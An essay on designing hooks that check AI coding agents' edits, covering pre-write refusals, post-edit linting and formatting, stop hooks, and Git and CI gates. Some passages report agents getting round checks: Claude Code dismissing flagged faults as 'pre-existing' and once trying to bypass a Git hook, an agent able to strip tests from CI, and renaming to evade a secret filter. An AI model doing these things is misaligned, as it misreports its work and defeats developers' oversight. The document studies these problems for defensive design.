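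Reading the manifest correctly isn't enough to determine which version the project gets. YUL accepts a range that permits the latest release, but the package manager may install an older release in that range. For example, the lockfile, which records the exact versions to install, may still list the older one.

An earlier version of YUL checked only exact version numbers. KTH, the Stockholm university where YUL's authors work, published a test of that version using registry data from July 2026. YUL corrected a stale version number in 9 of 20 small tasks but let every range through, including one for pandas that excluded the latest release. It also allowed the write if the registry lookup failed. YUL's coverage has grown as its authors have found gaps, and it now checks ranges too. But a pre-write hook can check only the declarations its parser recognises, and only when the agent writes them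 with a tool the hook monitors.

### Is the latest release the safest?

YUL's rule also assumes that newer releases are safer. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security problems as up-to-date ones. That supports regular updates, but it doesn't show that a release from this morning is safer than one from last week.

Many developers now deliberately wait before adopting new package releases. In September 2025 an attacker took over one maintainer's account and published malicious versions of `chalk`, `debug` and about a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, these versions were available for about two hours. Dependabot now waits at least three days after a release before it proposes an update, unless the update fixes a security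 problem. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks from 2018 to 2026, which found that a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. The review covers only attacks that someone noticed, and a delay does little against a backdoor that stays dormant for months.

Developers call this waiting period a cooldown. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular repositories during the ten months after Dependabot introduced the setting, when it was still optional. They found 135 adopters, and most of the configurations with a general delay used seven days. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 adoptions whose motive they could establish. A linter's warning had prompted many of the adoptions, so these numbers reflect what projects accept as good practice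 and don't measure how many attacks the delay stopped.

Several package managers, including npm, pnpm, pip and uv, now have a built-in cooldown setting. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed the practice on his blog, gives the main objection, which is that delaying an update that fixes a vulnerability leaves the software open to attack for longer. He still recommends cooldowns, together with close attention to security advisories.

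YUL's rule conflicts with a cooldown whenever a release is only a few days old. Suppose a project tells its package manager to ignore releases less than a week old, and numpy 2.5.4 came out yesterday. If the agent pins the previous version, YUL blocks the write, but if it pins 2.5.4, the package manager won't install it. A loose range such as `numpy>=2` satisfies both, because it permits the latest release, as YUL requires, and the package manager can pick an older one. But when YUL corrects a stale range, it suggests one that starts at the latest release, so the package manager can't install any version in it.

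The conflict is more serious for agents than for update bots. A bot's pull request may wait some time for a reviewer, but an agent that follows YUL's correction may install and run the newest release within a minute, possibly during the few hours when a malicious version is available.

The hook could instead require the newest release that is at least a week old, and allow a younger one only if it fixes a known vulnerability. This rule would keep most of YUL's benefit, because the agents' stale versions were usually far older than a week. DeepSeek wrote version 5.11.4 of the testing package `junit-jupiter` in all three runs of one task, when the latest release was 6.1.3. A hook with a seven-day delay would also have blocked 5.11.4, because KTH had already found version 6.1.2 in the registry in its July test, more than two months before Sharma and colleagues recorded the latest releases for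 their experiment.

### False blocks from a crude pattern

YUL blocks writes based on a fact it can look up. Many pre-write hooks rely on clues in the text, which makes false blocks harder to avoid. Palencia and colleagues published a sample hook for Gemini CLI meant to keep passwords and access keys out of the code. It blocks a write if the proposed text contains `password`, `secret`, a few spellings of `api_key`, or a string in the format of an Amazon access key.

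The word "password" appears in a great deal of harmless code. The hook would refuse a function named `reset_password`, or an HTML form with a password field. It would also refuse this line, which reads the password from the environment so that it doesn't have to be in the source:

`password = os.environ["DB_PASSWORD"]`

The pattern is case-sensitive, so the hook would allow this one, which contains an actual password:

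`DB_PASSWORD = "hunter2"`

The hook can also refuse an edit because of code the agent hasn't changed. The replacement text in an edit often repeats a few of the surrounding lines, and the script searches all of that text. An agent that fixes an unrelated line in a login function could therefore run into the refusal repeatedly.

According to Palencia and colleagues, the agent receives a clear explanation and can correct itself. The script explains a block with the message "Security Policy: Potential secret detected in content," which doesn't give the line or the word that matched. If the file contains a real key, the model can probably find it. If the block is a false positive, there is nothing to correct, and the model may try renaming `password` to `pwd`, which would let the write through without making the code any safer.

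A better pattern would look for a quoted value assigned to a name like `password`, in upper or lower case, and ignore values that the program reads from elsewhere. It would still flag some harmless code, since a test may need a made-up password. In Claude Code, the hook could return `ask` for doubtful cases and refuse only text in the exact format of a known type of key. Checks that need several files to agree can also fail before a write because the change is only half finished.

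Even a perfect pattern wouldn't remove every copy of a secret, because the model has already written it into the tool call by the time the hook runs. Anthropic warns that when a hook blocks a developer's prompt, the blocked text can similarly remain in the session's transcript file on disk. The hook keeps the secret out of the project, but the developer should still replace it if it is real.

### Writing a refusal the agent can act on

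The model receives only the refusal message from a blocking hook, so that message largely determines its next attempt. YUL's messages are a good starting point. They name each package, give the version the agent proposed and the one to use instead, and list all the faults together so that one retry can fix them. The replacement version comes from the registry, so the model doesn't have to guess again from memory.

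DeepSeek's doubts suggest two additions: who is refusing the write, and where the agent can check the claim. The compatibility cases suggest a third, which is what to do if the rule doesn't fit. For the GitHub Actions example, a message might read:

> The project's dependency hook blocked this write to `.github/workflows/test.yml`. The file uses `actions/checkout@v4`, and the latest release is v7.0.1. The tags in the `actions/checkout` repository show the matching commit. If the project needs v4, leave the file unchanged and ask the developer.

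Most of this message consists of facts. Anthropic recommends factual wording for any context a hook adds to a conversation, because text that looks like a system command from outside can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection. Claude may then show the text to the user instead of acting on it.

A label inside the message, such as "the project's dependency hook", is weak proof of origin because an attacker can write it too. The harness can provide stronger proof, since it knows which program produced the text and can mark it in a way that a file or web page can't imitate. Claude Code's prefix and system prompt together come close to this. They also make mistakes in the hook more serious, because the model treats everything in the message as coming from the user. A hook that copied a package's description from the registry into its refusal would give the user's authority to whoever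 wrote the description. It is safer to include only names and version numbers that the hook has checked.

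## The case for checking after the edit: reporting a fault or rewriting the code

A post-edit hook works on a real file, so a team can use its existing linter, type checker and formatter with their existing settings. Developers who prefer to check after the edit also want to avoid holding up the agent. If a hook refuses an edit, the agent has to submit the whole edit again, but if the hook reports a fault afterward, the agent can fix just the faulty line.

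Many changes also break the code partway through. Suppose an agent needs to add a second argument, `timezone`, to the function `parse_date(text)`, and that another file calls the function. If the agent edits the function first, the call lacks an argument. If it edits the call first, the call passes an argument that the function doesn't accept. A type checker finds an error either way, so a pre-write hook that required a clean result would block both edits, and the agent could never start. A post-edit hook lets the first edit stand and reports the broken call. If thirty places call the function, the type checker's errors show the agent which calls to change next.

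Checking after the edit leaves faulty code on disk until the agent repairs it. A development server that reloads changed files may run that code in the meantime. For most faults this does no harm, because the agent can repair them in its next step.

### Reporting: a quick check after each edit

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness with such a check. Whenever the agent edits or writes a Python file, the harness runs the linter Ruff, the simpler linter pyflakes or, failing those, a bare syntax check. It adds the findings to the tool result without changing the file. The check is built into the harness, but it does the same job as a reporting hook.

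The check after the edit looks for syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports. If the agent renames the variable `total` to `amount` but misses one line, the result of the edit includes a warning that `total` is undefined on that line. Without the check, the agent would depend on a test to find the mistake. Python looks up a name only when it runs the line, so tests can miss a wrong name in a rarely used branch.

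The study doesn't measure how much the check helps. Fan and colleagues varied the agent's planning, its tools and the handling of its conversation history, but never varied the check on its own. Only the bash-only setting removed it. In that setting, the agent had to work through the shell without its tools for reading, searching and editing files, and it lost the check because the check ran only after edits made with those tools.

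The researchers ran both settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench: all tools | SWE-bench: bash only | Terminal-Bench: all tools | Terminal-Bench: bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
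| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The check does not explain the large drops. In the bash-only setting, Mistral ended 32.8% of its SWE-bench runs without editing any file, compared with 1.2% when it had all its tools, and a check that follows an edit can't affect those runs. The smallest Nemotron model kept calling tools that no longer existed, which ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs.

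The largest Nemotron model solved more SWE-bench issues without the extra tools and the check, at $1.11 per task instead of $2.33. It could still run a linter or the tests from the shell, so the result shows that a capable model can manage without an automatic check after each edit, not that checking is useless.

The study also shows how much a hook on the editing tools could miss. Even with all the tools available, Mistral used the shell for 40.4% of its actions in the project on SWE-bench and 71.9% on Terminal-Bench, though some of those actions only read files. In Claude Code, a developer can instead run the hook after every successful tool call and have it use Git to find which files changed. The hook also needs an entry under a separate event, `PostToolUseFailure`, because a command can change a file and then fail. For example, `sed -i 's/total/amount/' cart.py && pytest` rewrites the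 file and then fails if a test does, so a hook that runs only after successful calls would miss the change.

### Reports that come too early

A check after each edit also runs on unfinished work. Fan and colleagues' check would flag an import that the agent adds before the code that uses it, or an undefined name if the agent writes the code first. In both cases the next edit would remove the fault. The agent may ignore the warning or waste a step on it, for example by deleting the import and adding it back later.

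Claude Code can delay a check until a batch of edits is finished. The model can request several tool calls at once. `PostToolUse` runs separately for each call, while `PostToolBatch` runs once after all of them have finished, before the model sees the results. A linter run at that point checks the import together with the code that uses it. If the agent spreads its edits over several steps, the linter still checks a half-finished change, so a project-wide type check may fit better at the end of the turn.

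The order of the checks also matters. Anthropic says Claude Code runs all the hooks for an event in parallel, as Codex does. If a developer registers a formatter and a linter as two hooks, the linter may read the file before the formatter has finished and report spacing errors that the formatter is about to fix. A single script that runs the formatter and then the linter avoids this.

Claude Code can have another language model check an edit against rules that need judgement. If that model objects after an edit, Claude Code by default ends the turn and shows the developer the reason as a warning, which may surprise a developer who only wanted a report. The developer has to set `continueOnBlock` to true for Claude Code to send the reason to the agent and let it continue.

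### The SWE-agent experiment

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) directly tested linting each edit in *SWE-agent*, an early coding agent built around GPT-4 Turbo. The agent's edit command replaced a range of lines with new text, and a linter then checked the result. If the edit had introduced a serious error, such as wrong indentation or an extra parenthesis, the editor discarded it, showed the model the error with the code before and after the edit, and prompted it to try again.

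The researchers compared three versions of the agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of GitHub issues.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Edit command with linting | 18.0% |
| Edit command without linting | 15.0% |
| No edit command, shell only for edits | 10.3% |

Linting added 3 percentage points, or nine tasks. Chance could explain much of so small a difference, especially as Yang and colleagues found that the agent often solved different tasks from one run to the next. The edit command made a larger difference than the linter.

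SWE-agent's editor rejected faulty edits, so in effect it worked like a blocking pre-write hook. The version without linting removed both the rejection and the error message, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent benefited from a file that stayed free of syntax errors or from learning about its mistake at once. A third version that left the faulty edit in place and showed the message would have separated the two effects. The result gives some support to checking every edit immediately, but it doesn't show that reporting a fault is better than refusing the edit.

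The editor's refusals kept errors out of the file, but many agents got stuck making failed edits. On the full benchmark, 1,185 of 2,294 runs (51.7%) contained at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Hard edits fail more often in the first place, which probably explains part of the fall. Still, when the researchers used a language model to sort the failures on unsolved SWE-bench Lite tasks, they attributed 23.4% to a series of failed edits.

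It is doubtful how much of this applies to current agents. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and editing by line number made it easy to cut a block in the wrong place or paste code at the wrong indentation level. Many agents now replace an exact piece of text instead, which *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes as current best practice. Newer models probably make fewer syntax errors, so checking for them should help less than it did in 2024. A repeat of the linting comparison with a 2025 or 2026 model is hard to find, so the benefit of a post-edit linter today is unknown.

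### Rewriting: a formatter after every edit

A report costs at least part of a model step, because the model has to read it and make another edit. That is a poor use of a language model if the fault is a misplaced space. An auto-correcting hook fixes it without involving the model. In Anthropic's formatter example, the hook runs this command after each use of Claude Code's two file-writing tools:

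`jq -r '.tool_input.file_path' | xargs npx prettier --write`

The program `jq` extracts the file's path from the event, `xargs` passes the path to Prettier, and `--write` makes Prettier overwrite the file with the formatted version.

A hook can also fix some faults and report the rest. Ultracite, a tool that sets up linters and formatters for a project, installs such a hook in eight coding agents. According to Ultracite's *Agent Hooks*, the hook formats the edited file and applies the linter's automatic fixes. If problems remain, it prints them to standard error and exits with code 2. It changes only the files that the agent just edited, and does nothing if it can't find a path in its input, so it won't rewrite other files the developer is working on.

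After an edit, a hook can fix some faults and report the rest, but not every tool passes the report to the agent. Claude Code shows the remaining problems to the model. Codex does too, but it shows them in place of the edit's result, even though the edit has gone through. Cursor's hook passes no output to the agent, and Copilot's command-line and cloud agents show the output only to the developer. In these tools, the hook still changes the agent's code, but the agent isn't shown the faults that the hook couldn't fix.

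### The file no longer matches the agent's copy

A formatter changes text that the model has just written and will expect to find again. Suppose the agent adds this line to a JavaScript file:

`const label = 'Total'`

With its default settings, Prettier turns it into:

`const label = "Total";`

The conversation still contains the first version. Two steps later, the agent tries to change the label to "Subtotal" by asking the editing tool to replace `const label = 'Total'`. The tool can't find that exact text, so it returns an error. This error is most likely on the lines the agent wrote most recently, which are often the ones it edits next.

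Claude Code users have run into this. Morph's *Error* (2025) says the message "String to replace not found in file" typically appears after a formatter or another tool has modified the file. Morph sells a competing editing tool, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its page dates from May 2025 and points to a single user's bug report, so it doesn't show how often current agents fail this way.

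The failed edit does no damage, but the agent has to read the file again and retry. If it retries with the same text, it fails again. Fan and colleagues' harness limits such loops by sending the model a reminder after five identical failing calls in a row and ending the run after eight.

Overwriting the whole file from an old copy is more dangerous, because the tool has no text to match and returns no error. If the hook only formatted the file, the formatter runs again and nothing is lost. But if the hook also corrected the code, or the developer edited the file in the meantime, the overwrite undoes that work. To guard against this, Fan and colleagues' harness keeps a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. A changed hash means that something other than the agent modified the file.

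The simplest remedy is to show the model what is now on disk. SWE-agent did this by displaying the updated part of the file after every edit. In Claude Code, a hook can compare the file before and after formatting and return the changed lines in the `additionalContext` field, which Anthropic says appears next to the tool result. Returning the whole file would work less well, because Claude Code saves text over 10,000 characters to disk and gives the model only the path and a short preview. A team can also avoid the mismatch during the turn by running the formatter only at the commit.

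### The import that disappears

An automatic fix can also delete code that the agent is about to need. Consider a hook that runs `ruff check --fix` after every edit to a Python file:

1. The agent adds `import json` at the top of `orders.py`.
2. Nothing in the file uses `json` yet, so Ruff deletes the line.
3. The agent adds a function that calls `json.loads(text)`.
4. Python raises a `NameError` when the program reaches that call.

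If the hook also reports undefined names, the agent sees the error right after step 3. It has to take an extra step to add the import again, but this time Ruff keeps it because the code uses it. If the hook only makes fixes and doesn't report what remains, the error goes unnoticed until something runs the function.

Deleting an unused import from finished code is almost always harmless, although importing a Python module runs the code in it, so the deletion can occasionally change what a program does. Programmers normally regard the deletion as safe. The Coatless Professor's *ruff cheatsheet* lists it among the safe fixes that Ruff applies, and Calmcode's *ruff*, a programming tutorial, calls it easy because it has no consequences. But a linter checks only the current contents of the file, so it can't distinguish an import that someone forgot to remove from one that the agent added ten seconds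 ago for its next edit.

Ultracite's hook leaves unused imports in place to avoid deleting any that the agent has added but not yet used, according to its documentation. The hook turns off their removal in Biome and ESLint, and the automatic fix in Oxlint, the third linter it supports, doesn't remove them anyway. The documentation gives no figures for how often such deletions happened before the change. A later check can still remove unused imports once the agent has finished, when they are more likely to be unnecessary.

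### When to refuse, report or rewrite

Long before agents used linters, linter makers had to decide which fixes the tools could apply without asking. Astral's *Ruff v0.1.0* divides Ruff's fixes into safe ones, which keep the meaning and intent of the code, and unsafe ones, which may change its meaning. Ruff applies only the safe fixes unless the developer asks for the unsafe ones.

Astral's example of an unsafe fix concerns code that takes the first item of a collection. The expression `list(rows)[0]` copies the whole collection into a list just to read one item. The faster form, `next(iter(rows))`, reads the first item and stops. In Astral's timing, with 100 million numbers, the slow form took 1.69 seconds and the fast one less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. But the two forms behave differently when the collection is empty. The slow form raises an `IndexError` and the fast one a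 `StopIteration`, which matters in code like this:

```python
try:
    first = list(rows)[0]
except IndexError:
    first = None
```

After the fix, an empty collection no longer sets `first` to `None` but stops the program with an error that the `except` line doesn't catch. If a hook applied the fix silently, it would break correct code that the agent had written. The tests would show this only if one of them used an empty collection.

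The same reasoning gives three tests for what a hook should do about a fault:

- **Is there only one right fix?** A formatter with fixed settings produces one result. An undefined name may be a typing error, a missing import or a variable the agent forgot to create, and only the agent can work out which.
- **Does the fix preserve behaviour?** Changing quotation marks does, as long as the formatter handles any quotes inside the text. Replacing `list(rows)[0]` may not.
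- **Can someone undo the step?** Git can restore a committed file. Nothing in the repository can take back a request to an outside service.

A hook has to block a step beforehand if nobody can undo it. When a step can be undone, the hook should rewrite the code only if there is one right fix and that fix preserves behaviour. Otherwise it should report the fault.

| Fault | One right fix? | Does the fix preserve behaviour? | Can someone undo the step? | Response |
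|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong spacing or quotation marks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rewrite |
| Undefined name | No | Depends on the fix | Yes | Report |
| Unused import in unfinished work | No: delete it, or write the code that needs it | Not if later code needs it | Yes | Report, or wait until the work is finished |
| Slow `list(rows)[0]` | Yes | No, if the collection may be empty | Yes | Report |
| Installing a package that nobody has approved | No | Does not apply | Not reliably: its install script has already run | Refuse |
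| Deleting customer records | No | Does not apply | Often not | Refuse |

The import row shows a case where Ruff's division of fixes into safe and unsafe does not suit a hook. Ruff classes the removal of an unused import as safe on the assumption that the file is complete. A developer can move individual rules from safe to unsafe with the `extend-unsafe-fixes` setting. With the unused-import rule in that list, a post-edit hook would still report the import but would no longer delete it.

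Whether someone can undo an edit depends on the file. Anthropic's example pre-write hook protects `.env`, `package-lock.json` and everything in `.git/`. Projects usually keep `.env`, which holds passwords and other local settings, out of Git, so Git has no earlier copy to restore. The `.git/` directory contains the history that an undo relies on. But `package-lock.json` is normally in Git and easy to restore. The better reason to block direct edits to it is that npm generates the file, so it should be changed by running npm.

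For generated files in general, a report may be enough. One of Anthropic's sample messages reads, "This file is generated. Edit src/schema.ts and run `bun generate` instead." The agent's edit stays in the file until the generator next runs and overwrites it, but the agent can learn from the message where to make a lasting change.

The choice is less clear for syntax errors. By these tests the hook should report them, because the agent can undo them and there is often more than one way to fix them. SWE-agent instead refused edits that introduced them, which keeps the file as the model last saw it and prevents other programs from running the broken version. But a refusal makes the agent send the whole edit again, and it rules out changes that leave the code invalid between edits, such as adding `try:` in one edit and the matching `except` in the next. Reporting seems the better default for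 an agent that makes small edits and rarely breaks the syntax. A team whose development server reloads every saved file might reasonably choose to refuse.

The choice should also depend on how much harm a mistaken check can do. A wrong report wastes one of the agent's steps. A wrong refusal stops legitimate work, but the agent can at least see that it was blocked. A wrong rewrite can introduce a bug that neither the agent nor the developer wrote and that neither has a reason to look for. An auto-correcting hook therefore needs a higher standard of proof than a reporting one, and it should always tell the model what it changed.

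## The case for judging the finished change: end of turn, commit and server

The main argument for late checks is that compilers and test suites need a complete program. While an agent is still adding the `timezone` argument to `parse_date`, tests fail even if its work is good. Once the agent has updated every call, a failing test is far more likely to indicate a real fault.

People's commits already pass through Git hooks and CI, so a project that checks agents' work there needs only one set of rules, which still applies if the team switches agents. Checking the finished change also catches changes made by any route, including shell commands. For teams that must see every file change, Anthropic suggests an end-of-turn hook that scans the whole working tree.

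Agents don't reliably run such checks themselves. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that agents followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing turns with a recognisable checking command before they edited again or finished. This measure understates how careful agents are, since one that makes ten edits and then runs the tests scores one in ten. Even so, agents leave plenty of checking to automate.

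### When the agent tries to stop

Suppose the agent has repaired the date function and writes its closing summary. Claude Code runs the `Stop` hook, which runs the test suite. One test fails because the function now accepts 30 February. The hook exits with code 2, and the model receives the test's output as the reason to continue. The model corrects the function and tries to stop again, and the hook reruns the tests. If they pass, the turn ends.

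The `Stop` hook runs whenever the model finishes responding, whether or not the task is complete, so if a developer only asks what a function does, the whole test suite runs after the answer. The hook could skip the tests when there are no uncommitted changes, but it would then also skip them when the agent has just committed its work. It is safer to record the project's state at the start of the turn and compare it with the state at the end. The agent may also be waiting for a command that it left running in the background. Claude Code lists such tasks in the hook's input, so the hook can postpone judging the change.

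Claude Code has a narrower event, `TaskCompleted`, which fires when an agent marks an item on its task list as done. In Anthropic's example, the hook runs `npm test` and keeps the task open if the tests fail. This avoids testing after every answer, but it misses work that the agent never put on the list.

### Loops without end

A test may fail for a reason the agent can't fix, such as an offline database. The hook then blocks the agent every time it tries to stop, and the agent may keep changing working code, trying to make the test pass.

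After the hook has sent the agent back eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the next refusal and ends the turn. But the count returns to zero whenever the model calls a tool, so the limit only stops a model that keeps replying that it has finished. Most models would edit a file after each refusal and so never reach the limit.

The harness also passes the hook a flag, `stop_hook_active`, which is true if a stop hook has already sent the agent back. Anthropic advises scripts to check the flag and exit early. That does prevent the loop, but if the hook exits before running the tests, the agent gets only one correction and nobody checks it. A script can instead allow a fixed number of retries:

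```bash
#!/bin/bash
input=$(cat)
id=$(echo "$input" | jq -r '.session_id')
active=$(echo "$input" | jq -r '.stop_hook_active')
count="/tmp/stop-retries-$id"

[ "$active" = "true" ] || echo 0 > "$count"
tries=$(cat "$count")

if output=$(npm test 2>&1); then exit 0; fi

if [ "$tries" -ge 3 ]; then
  echo '{"systemMessage": "Tests still fail after three retries."}'
  exit 0
fi

echo $((tries + 1)) > "$count"
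echo "$output" | tail -n 40 >&2
exit 2
```

The script sends the agent back at most three times, each time with the last 40 lines of the test output. After that, it lets the agent stop and reports to the developer that the tests still fail. If a language model decides whether the turn can end, instead of a script, it can mark the condition as impossible to meet, and Claude Code then lets the agent stop.

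Codex seems to have removed its limit on consecutive refusals to stop. *[hooks] stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* (Eternal, 2026) describes a patch that appears to belong to Codex. Before the patch, a hook could not refuse a stop twice in a row. The patch adds the same flag as Claude Code's and lets hooks continue the turn indefinitely, so whoever writes the hook has to set the limit.

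Several hooks may also object at once. Eternal's patch joins their messages. The harness in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), built for scientific agents, instead lets through only the most urgent message each turn, on the grounds that several at once scatter the model's attention. For test failures, joining the messages seems better, because the agent can often fix several failures in one pass.

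### Sending the agent back without a test

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of reopening an agent's work, using seven coding models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Their completion gates ran no tests. The harness only asked the agent to check its work or rejected the work outright. In other runs, a separate, cheaper model acted as a critic. It started with a fresh context, ran its own checks and returned its findings to the agent.

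| Check before acceptance | Terminal-Bench gain, points | SWE-bench gain, points | Cost relative to no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the work and tell the agent to continue | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
| Ask the agent, earlier in the run, to recheck | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.13 to 1.20 times |
| Critic reviews the work | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The researchers advise against asking the agent to recheck its own work at the end, because the gains are small for the cost. After one form of rejection, agents changed files in 86% to 96% of the Terminal-Bench runs. Without any check they solved 55% of those tasks, so they were probably often changing work that was already right. In one run, when asked to recheck, Kimi-K2.7-Code committed test content to the branches it was supposed to deliver, left it there and failed the task.

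The critic did better because it could give the agent new information. On a task to rewrite a COBOL program in Python, Qwen3.7-Max's solution passed the agent's own checks. The critic tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the COBOL record had no room for one. The agent reproduced the fault and fixed it.

A hook that runs the project's tests also reports a specific failure to the agent, and it sends the agent back to work only when a test fails. The advice from Zhang and colleagues is a reason to avoid the simpler substitute, a hook that always prompts the agent with "Are you sure?" It doesn't apply directly to a hook that runs tests, because they didn't study one.

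### Proofs under the Harness Hook Language

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, combined hooks before edits with a much stricter check at the end of the turn. Their system, Aria, has Claude Code write proofs in Coq, a program for stating claims (lemmas) about software and proving them step by step. Coq's core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

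The researchers wrote the rules for the agent in their own Harness Hook Language, which attaches Python functions to the agent's actions. A simplified version of Aria has five hooks:

| Hook | When it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `no_banned` | Before an edit | Refuses proof shortcuts, such as `admit`, `Admitted` or an axiom that assumes the result |
| `check_imports` | Before an edit | Refuses new imports |
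| `safe_command` | Before a shell command | Refuses builds and file deletion |
| `iris_lint` | End of turn | Checks the library's style conventions |
| `verify_proof` | End of turn | Has the kernel check the file, and confirms that no target lemma is missing or altered |

`Admitted` tells Coq to accept a lemma without a complete proof, so a file that contains it can still compile. The kernel check therefore has to be combined with the ban on such shortcuts, and with the search for missing lemmas in case the agent deletes the claim it was meant to prove.

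A search of the finished file could also have enforced the ban. With a check before each edit, the agent learns about the rule at once, but it can't use `admit` as a placeholder for a hard step while it finishes the rest, which is a legitimate and common practice among people writing Coq proofs. The researchers left the style checks until later so that the model could first concentrate on finding a proof that works.

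When the kernel rejects a proof, the harness returns the line, the error message and what remained to be proved at that point. A program outside the agent then resumes the session with this feedback, up to 30 tries. Because that program keeps the count, the model can't reset it with a tool call. The harness also stops any step that runs for more than 300 seconds.

Aria proved every lemma in all four of the main test sets, using Claude Opus 4.7.

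| Set | Lemmas | Accepted at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Core of Iris, a library for reasoning about concurrent programs | 4,257 | 79.2% |
| Proofs about Rust's standard libraries | 217 | 73% |
| reglang, on regular languages | 318 | 75.5% |
| Part of Iris rewritten for another prover, Lean | 72 | 90.3% |

Kan and colleagues report no run with any of the hooks removed, so the contribution of each hook is unknown. The retry counts give partial evidence for the end-of-turn check. On the Iris core, 884 lemmas needed at least one retry, and without any check those faulty first attempts would have stood. An agent that could compile its own work would have found some of them, but `safe_command` forbade compiling because stray build files could corrupt the project. The retry counts don't measure the value of the bans enforced before edits.

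One Iris lemma needed 28 retries, so it would have counted as a failure under a limit of eight. A generous limit makes sense here because the kernel checks proofs reliably and the model can see from each rejection exactly where the proof failed. Aria allows only two rounds of polishing for style and then keeps the proof it has, since a correct but clumsy proof is still usable.

The comparison with earlier systems is less informative. An earlier language-model prover proved barely one in eight of the reglang lemmas, but it didn't use Opus 4.7, and the model clearly matters. In the same harness, the open model Kimi K2.6 proved all of a set of 40 short lemmas but took about seven times as long as Opus. On proofs longer than about fifty lines, it often failed even after 30 tries.

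### The Git pre-commit hook in practice

Even with the pre-commit tool, a check on the staged change can give the wrong result because of files that aren't staged. The tool sets aside unstaged changes in files that Git tracks, but leaves new, untracked files in place. If the agent creates `timezones.py`, imports it in `dates.py` and stages only `dates.py`, the tests pass at the commit, but the import fails in CI.

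By default the tool also gives each check only the names of the staged files, which works for a formatter. But a type checker run only on `dates.py` can miss a broken call to `parse_date` in a file the agent didn't touch, so a project should configure its type checker and tests to run on the whole codebase.

Formatters cause a failure that can puzzle people as well as agents:

1. The agent stages `orders.py` and runs `git commit`.
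2. The tool runs the formatter, which rewrites a line and exits with code 0.
3. The tool notices that the file has changed and reports the check as failed, so Git abandons the commit.
4. The agent stages the formatted file and commits again. This time the formatter has nothing to change, and the commit goes through.

The tool is right to fail the commit at step 3, because the formatter changed the file on disk, not the staged copy, and Git would have recorded the unformatted version. An agent can usually work this out from the message that a hook modified files. But if it then stages everything in the project, the second commit may include files that don't belong in it. If the formatter's changes overlap with unstaged edits to the same file, the tool discards the formatter's changes and restores the edits.

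Slow tests are a poor fit for a commit hook because every commit waits for them. With a 20-minute suite, like the one in Khatri's experiment, an agent that makes six small commits would wait two hours. A developer in that position is likely to commit less often or skip the hook. The agent's harness may also stop a slow commit before it finishes. Anthropic's documentation shows a command timing out after two minutes, and an agent could mistake the timeout for a failed check. Teams therefore often keep formatting, linting and a few fast tests at the commit and move the full suite to the push or to CI, where one run can cover all six commits.

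### Richardson's layers

In March 2026 the software architect Chris Richardson described how he combines these checks for Claude Code. Richardson (2026), in *GenAI-based development platform*, lists four guardrails:

| Guardrail | What it checks | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist for the agent | Dead code, linting, types, shell scripts, code health and test coverage | The agent following instructions |
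| Git pre-commit hook | Most of the same checks, plus the tests and a scan for secrets | The hook running on the developer's machine |
| CI on GitHub Actions | Tests, linting and, in at least one repository, a scan for secrets | GitHub's servers |
| Checks on the pull request | Code health, with a required score of 10 | GitHub refusing the merge |

Richardson added the hook partly because, despite the checklist, Claude Code would leave faults that the code-health tool had found, calling them "pre-existing" or acceptable. The hook's result doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for leaving a fault.

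He left one check, the dead-code detector, out of the hook because its findings need interpretation. Code that looks unused may have a caller the tool can't detect, so the check remains an instruction to the agent.

An agent can skip local Git hooks, as a developer can, and Richardson mentions that Claude Code once tried to bypass one. It hadn't tried with this hook when he wrote, and CI would repeat the tests and linting if it did. He also reports that the pull-request check now rarely fails, because the hook nearly always finds the problem first. This is one developer's experience, and he gives no counts, but it suggests that the local hook catches most problems and the server check is a backup for when the hook doesn't run.

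### A decision the agent cannot change

If an agent can skip every check on the developer's machine, the check that decides whether its code enters the project has to run somewhere else. On GitHub, an administrator can protect the main branch so that changes reach it only through a pull request, and can require specific checks to pass before a merge. These required checks apply equally to people and agents, whether or not the agents have working hooks.

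*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a skipped or neutral check satisfies GitHub's requirement for merging. If a mistyped condition makes GitHub skip the security scan, the merge can go ahead without it. Teams should therefore set up each check to report a failure when it can't run properly.

CI jobs are also usually defined in a file in the repository, so an agent that can edit the file can remove a test from the job that will check its change. A team can require a person to approve changes to that file, or block the agent from editing it, which Richardson planned to describe in a later article. The server's checks are also only secure if the agent's account can't change the branch's protection, which it could do with an administrator's credentials.

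A passed check can also be out of date. Suppose CI passes on one commit, a reviewer approves it, and the agent then pushes a small correction. Neither the result nor the approval covers the new code. Koch proposes that every test result and approval should identify the exact commit it applies to and the version of the rules in force. Immediately before merging, the system would check both and refuse the merge if either had changed. GitHub has settings for part of this, such as one that dismisses approvals when new commits arrive.

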